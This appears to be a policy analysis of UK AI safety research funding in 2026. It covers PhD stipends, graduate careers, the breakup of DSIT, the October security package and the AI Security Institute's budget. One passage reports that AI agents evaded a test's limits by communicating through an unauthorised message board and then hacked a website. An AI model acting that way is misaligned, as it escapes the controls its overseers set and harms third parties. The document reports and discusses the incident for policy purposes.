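The early centres already had economic aims. In 2019 Michael Luck, the first director of the King's and Imperial centre, wanted it to have a lasting effect on safe and trusted AI and to support UK industry. In October 2023 ministers listed AI safety and higher NHS productivity among the areas that needed talented researchers.

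Safety is much less prominent in the later schemes. Ministers presented the Spärck scholarships as a route into technology jobs, and UKRI linked the 2026 fellowships to the Industrial Strategy. The biggest change was that the Pioneer fellowships excluded most people who already worked on safety, whereas the 2019 and 2023 competitions let universities propose it as a subject and funded some of those that did.

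### What a PhD student gives up

UKRI's minimum stipend was £19,237 when York's first students started in 2024. UKRI raised it by 8% to £20,780 in October 2025, the largest real-terms rise since 2003. AcademicJobs' *UKRI PhD Stipend Increase 2026* lists £21,805 for 2026/27, or £23,805 in London.

Stipends are tax-free, so at English tax rates £21,805 is equivalent to a salary of about £25,400, and TechExpert's £31,000 to about £38,000. Senior AI researchers earn far more, even in the public sector. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. At the bottom of that range, the scientist would take home about £66,000 before pension contributions, roughly twice the TechExpert stipend.

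AI companies and the Institute may try to recruit students before they finish their PhDs. Suppose a company offers a student a £100,000 salary to leave after the first year, and the Institute offers £75,000, in line with Clifford's advice to pay at least 75% of private-sector rates. The table shows how much take-home pay the student would lose over three years by staying.

| Student's stipend | Compared with the company | Compared with the Institute |
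|---|---|---|
| £21,805 | £140,000 | £97,000 |
| £31,000 | £113,000 | £69,000 |

The salaries are invented, and leading AI companies may offer much more. In this example, TechExpert reduces the cost of staying by only about a fifth when the alternative is the company, and by a larger share when the alternative is the Institute.

### Where graduates go

There is little public evidence on how many safety PhD graduates stay in universities. The clearest figures are for another subject, biomedical AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni Destinations* reports that by autumn 2025, 42% of graduates from the university's 2019 centre in that field were in universities, 42% in industry, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. These percentages would fit a group of only 19 people, so a few job changes could alter them considerably. Safety graduates may also have different options, such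 as testing models for AI companies rather than doing biomedical research for drug companies.

The evidence on what former students of the King's and Imperial centre did next comes from six who spoke at its retreat in July 2026 (STAI CDT, 2026). Four had taken postdoctoral posts, one of them abroad. A fifth had run a project with ARIA funding, and the sixth had worked at a start-up. The six are less than a tenth of the 65 students the centre planned to train, and they may not be typical, because the organisers had invited them to give career advice.

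In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis, one of the four, described his new project on AI assistants that act for their users. An assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment might take the earliest one, even if someone else needs it more urgently. Willis planned to build tests that would help developers see how their models handle such conflicts. He said his PhD had been more theoretical and he was looking forward to work with a clearer practical use.

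Research funding after a PhD can be insecure. A PhD student at a doctoral centre has four years of funding, but the grant that paid for Willis's post lasted only 12 months, and the Institute has not announced a second round. A graduate who wants to stay at a university may therefore need to find a new funder within a year, while companies can offer a permanent job.

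## What did the 2026 change of prime minister do to safety funding?

In October 2026, three months after Burnham broke up DSIT, his government promised the Institute another £120 million. If the Institute receives all of it by March 2030, its funding under the 2025 Spending Review will rise from £240 million to £360 million. The government did not announce a call for university research alongside the money, and the same Budget cut the allocation for the department that funds the research councils.

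### A taskforce at the centre of government

Burnham announced the break-up of DSIT on 22 July. The government argued that technology and innovation underpinned all industry, culture and public services, so DSIT's work belonged in the departments responsible for them. Science went to BIST, and an enlarged culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

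Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It was to lead the government's AI strategy and unlock opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Its description, like the first description of the 2023 Taskforce, did not mention safety.

On 23 September, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Institute therefore has a more direct route to the prime minister's advisers than it had as a directorate of DSIT. Ministers do not appear to have given the Taskforce any research money to distribute.

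### Where the research bodies went

The government's fact sheet on the changes does not name UKRI, ARIA or the AIRR, but other evidence suggests that all three now come under BIST.

| Body | Department since July 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute | Cabinet Office | The government announced the move |
| UKRI | BIST | BIST gives UKRI most of its capital budget |
| AIRR | BIST | BIST officials take part in decisions on computing time |
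| ARIA | Probably BIST | Science moved there, and BIST is running a computing challenge with ARIA |

The evidence is weakest for ARIA. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) is a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah to Narayan, a minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Matt Clifford planned to remain ARIA's chair while taking what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic. Onwurah thought this was a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect ARIA's commercially valuable information. ARIA was losing its chair by the end of that month.

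### What the split means for academics

Until July, one secretary of state was responsible for both the Institute and UKRI, and DSIT had reserved the right to move research money between programmes. Moving money between the Institute and UKRI now requires agreement between two departments with different aims. BIST wants to support companies from "foundational research" to expansion, while the Cabinet Office is preparing for emergencies. Each could regard the Cambridge group's work on deceptive AI agents as the other's responsibility.

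The split also complicates joint work. EPSRC and Innovate UK assessed applications for the Institute's first grants, UKRI supported the Alignment Project, and the Institute has a guaranteed share of the AIRR. Narayan holds two posts, which should help keep these arrangements going, but a future prime minister could give them to different people.

Separate departments may protect the Institute from cuts to science. Coe expected BIST to lose around £1 billion, about eight times what the Institute gained. If both bodies had still been in DSIT, ministers might have looked to the Institute for some of the savings. But most university researchers depend far more on UKRI than on the Institute, so the Institute's gain is unlikely to make up for a cut to open research grants.

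### The October package

HM Treasury announced four security investments on 24 October, worth £415 million in total.

| Investment | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats, plus £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| The Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
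| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund |

The Institute's share is 29%. Most of the remaining £295 million will pay for using AI to defend the country rather than for studying whether AI systems are safe. For example, a hospital might use the new tools to find a security flaw in its network without anyone learning whether the AI agent doing the search would obey an order to stop.

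On Budget day, four days later, Healey added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Koopman also lists £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools, councils and other public services. The two additions bring the total to £479 million. The unit's subject is very close to the Cambridge group's, but its job is to monitor agents and handle incidents, so it may want finished tools more than long research projects.

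### What £120 million does to the Institute's budget

The Treasury's announcement did not give a period for the £120 million. The table shows two ways the Institute could spend it within the 2025 settlement, assuming the extra money starts in April 2027.

| £ million | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 settlement | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Extra money spread over three years | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 360 |
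| Extra money spread over two years | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 360 |

Either version more than reverses the cut in the settlement, since the Institute needed about £277 million over the four years to keep up with inflation. Universities would be better off with the three-year version, because a group that wins a grant in 2028 could reasonably hope for another in 2029. Under the two-year version, the Institute's budget would halve just when many projects were producing results.

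The increase will be smaller if some of the £120 million is for years after 2029/30. The government could also change the Institute's basic £60 million a year. In the Budget document, it promises a ten-year plan and another spending review, in which the Treasury could decide that the Institute no longer needs the full £60 million.

### What can universities apply for?

The Institute's £120 million is the best funding prospect for academics who study AI safety. The Alignment Project turned away 41 shortlisted applicants. Funding them all at its average grant of about £450,000 would have cost roughly £18 million, or 15% of the Institute's money. But the Treasury said the money was for testing, research and standards and did not mention grants, so the Institute could spend all of it on its own staff and computing.

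The AI Biosecurity Lab will probably need academic biologists, since Narayan said it would bring together "world-leading scientific expertise", but the partners the Treasury named are all companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice the public money for the laboratory. A biologist could use the credits to search genetic data for signs of a new pathogen, but not to pay a research assistant. The arrangement also makes the government more dependent on two companies whose models the Institute tests.

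The Treasury described the Manchester centre as an AI Centre of Excellence to "develop talent" and gave no details about its research. Shortly after the Budget, GCHQ and local universities launched a research centre in the same city, as the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre* reports. It will study how people and AI can work together, with attention to national security and the future of work. Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre* lists Manchester, Salford, Manchester Metropolitan and the Alan Turing Institute as partners. It is unclear whether the two centres are connected.

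Other money is mainly for companies. The Cyber Shield's challenge fund is for "UK AI and cyber security innovators", which could include a university spin-out. The UK government's separate £100 million competition for British AI companies includes the security testing of AI agents. This is very close to the Cambridge researchers' subject, but they would have to start or join a company to take part.

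Economists and sociologists may get some of a further £10 million a year that the Treasury promised for work on how AI will change jobs. Computer scientists may have a better chance of funding for AI verification, which checks whether developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems are true. For example, a university team might design a way for a company to prove that it ran a safety test without revealing the model. In October the Cabinet Office promised details of its support for this field "in the coming months".

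### Why ministers said they acted

Several incidents had made loss of control look like a practical problem. In July, OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, linked the October package to concern about incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

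The Cabinet Office gave a similar reason on 12 October, warning that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Officials were working with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond, and ministers were considering how companies should report near misses.

On the same day, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Burnham had given him a cabinet seat because the public expected the government to take AI's risks seriously. He compared the task to protecting children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's early laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed factory inspectors in 1833. The comparison supports expert public institutions like the Institute, but it is a weaker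 argument for funding academics, who have no inspection powers.

Ministers still made the growth argument. The Treasury said that stronger defences would give investors confidence and increase the use of AI, much as Donelan and Clifford had argued. It also cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. According to Koopman, Healey told MPs that AI was the clearest example of why the state was needed, and promised both security and sovereignty.

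The new prime minister probably affected the funding less than these incidents did. Narayan had already been AI minister under Starmer, and any government would have faced pressure to respond after AI agents hacked a well-known website. Burnham's own decisions are easier to see in the reorganisation, which gave the Institute and its minister more influence before the Treasury settled the Budget.

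### The Institute's letter to Burnham

The Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. Downing Street published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, when Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

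Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, on how to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. The letter and the attack came after the Budget, so they cannot explain the October money, though they could influence the next spending review.

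The Institute's warning is a good reason to pay for basic research. More tests would help officials find where today's safeguards fail, but someone must also invent methods that will work on stronger systems. Academics can do much of that work with open models and without security clearance. The Institute's own capacity for it is uncertain because Irving and several members of the alignment team had left or planned to leave that year.

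### A return to 2023, or a bigger state?

Burnham's government can fairly claim to have restored the priority Sunak gave AI safety in 2023. Ministers again talk about loss of control as a danger in its own right, the Institute is at the centre of government, and Britain again wants to lead an international agreement. The Institute would also have £100 million more over the four years than the Conservatives conditionally promised.

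The same package can also be read as spending on state capacity and defence. It pays for a laboratory, a vulnerability centre, a unit to deal with runaway agents and more government testing, all controlled by ministers or officials. Universities can apply to UKRI to study questions that no government department has raised, and can publish the results even if departments dislike them. None of the four October investments clearly pays for that kind of work.

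These two readings are compatible, because Sunak's government also spent its safety money mainly inside the state. At most about 6% of the original £100 million can be traced to universities. The same share of the new £120 million would be about £7 million, enough for 14 average UKRI grants.

There are still good reasons to build expertise inside government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the Institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In an emergency, ministers would need advisers who already know how the latest models behave.

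But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out that the Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access has been under threat. Anthropic had already decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 for assessment. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the Institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The extra £120 million can pay for more testers, but it does not guarantee that they will have models to test. If more companies withhold their models, the Institute will lose much of its advantage over university groups, and the case for sharing the money with those groups will be stronger.
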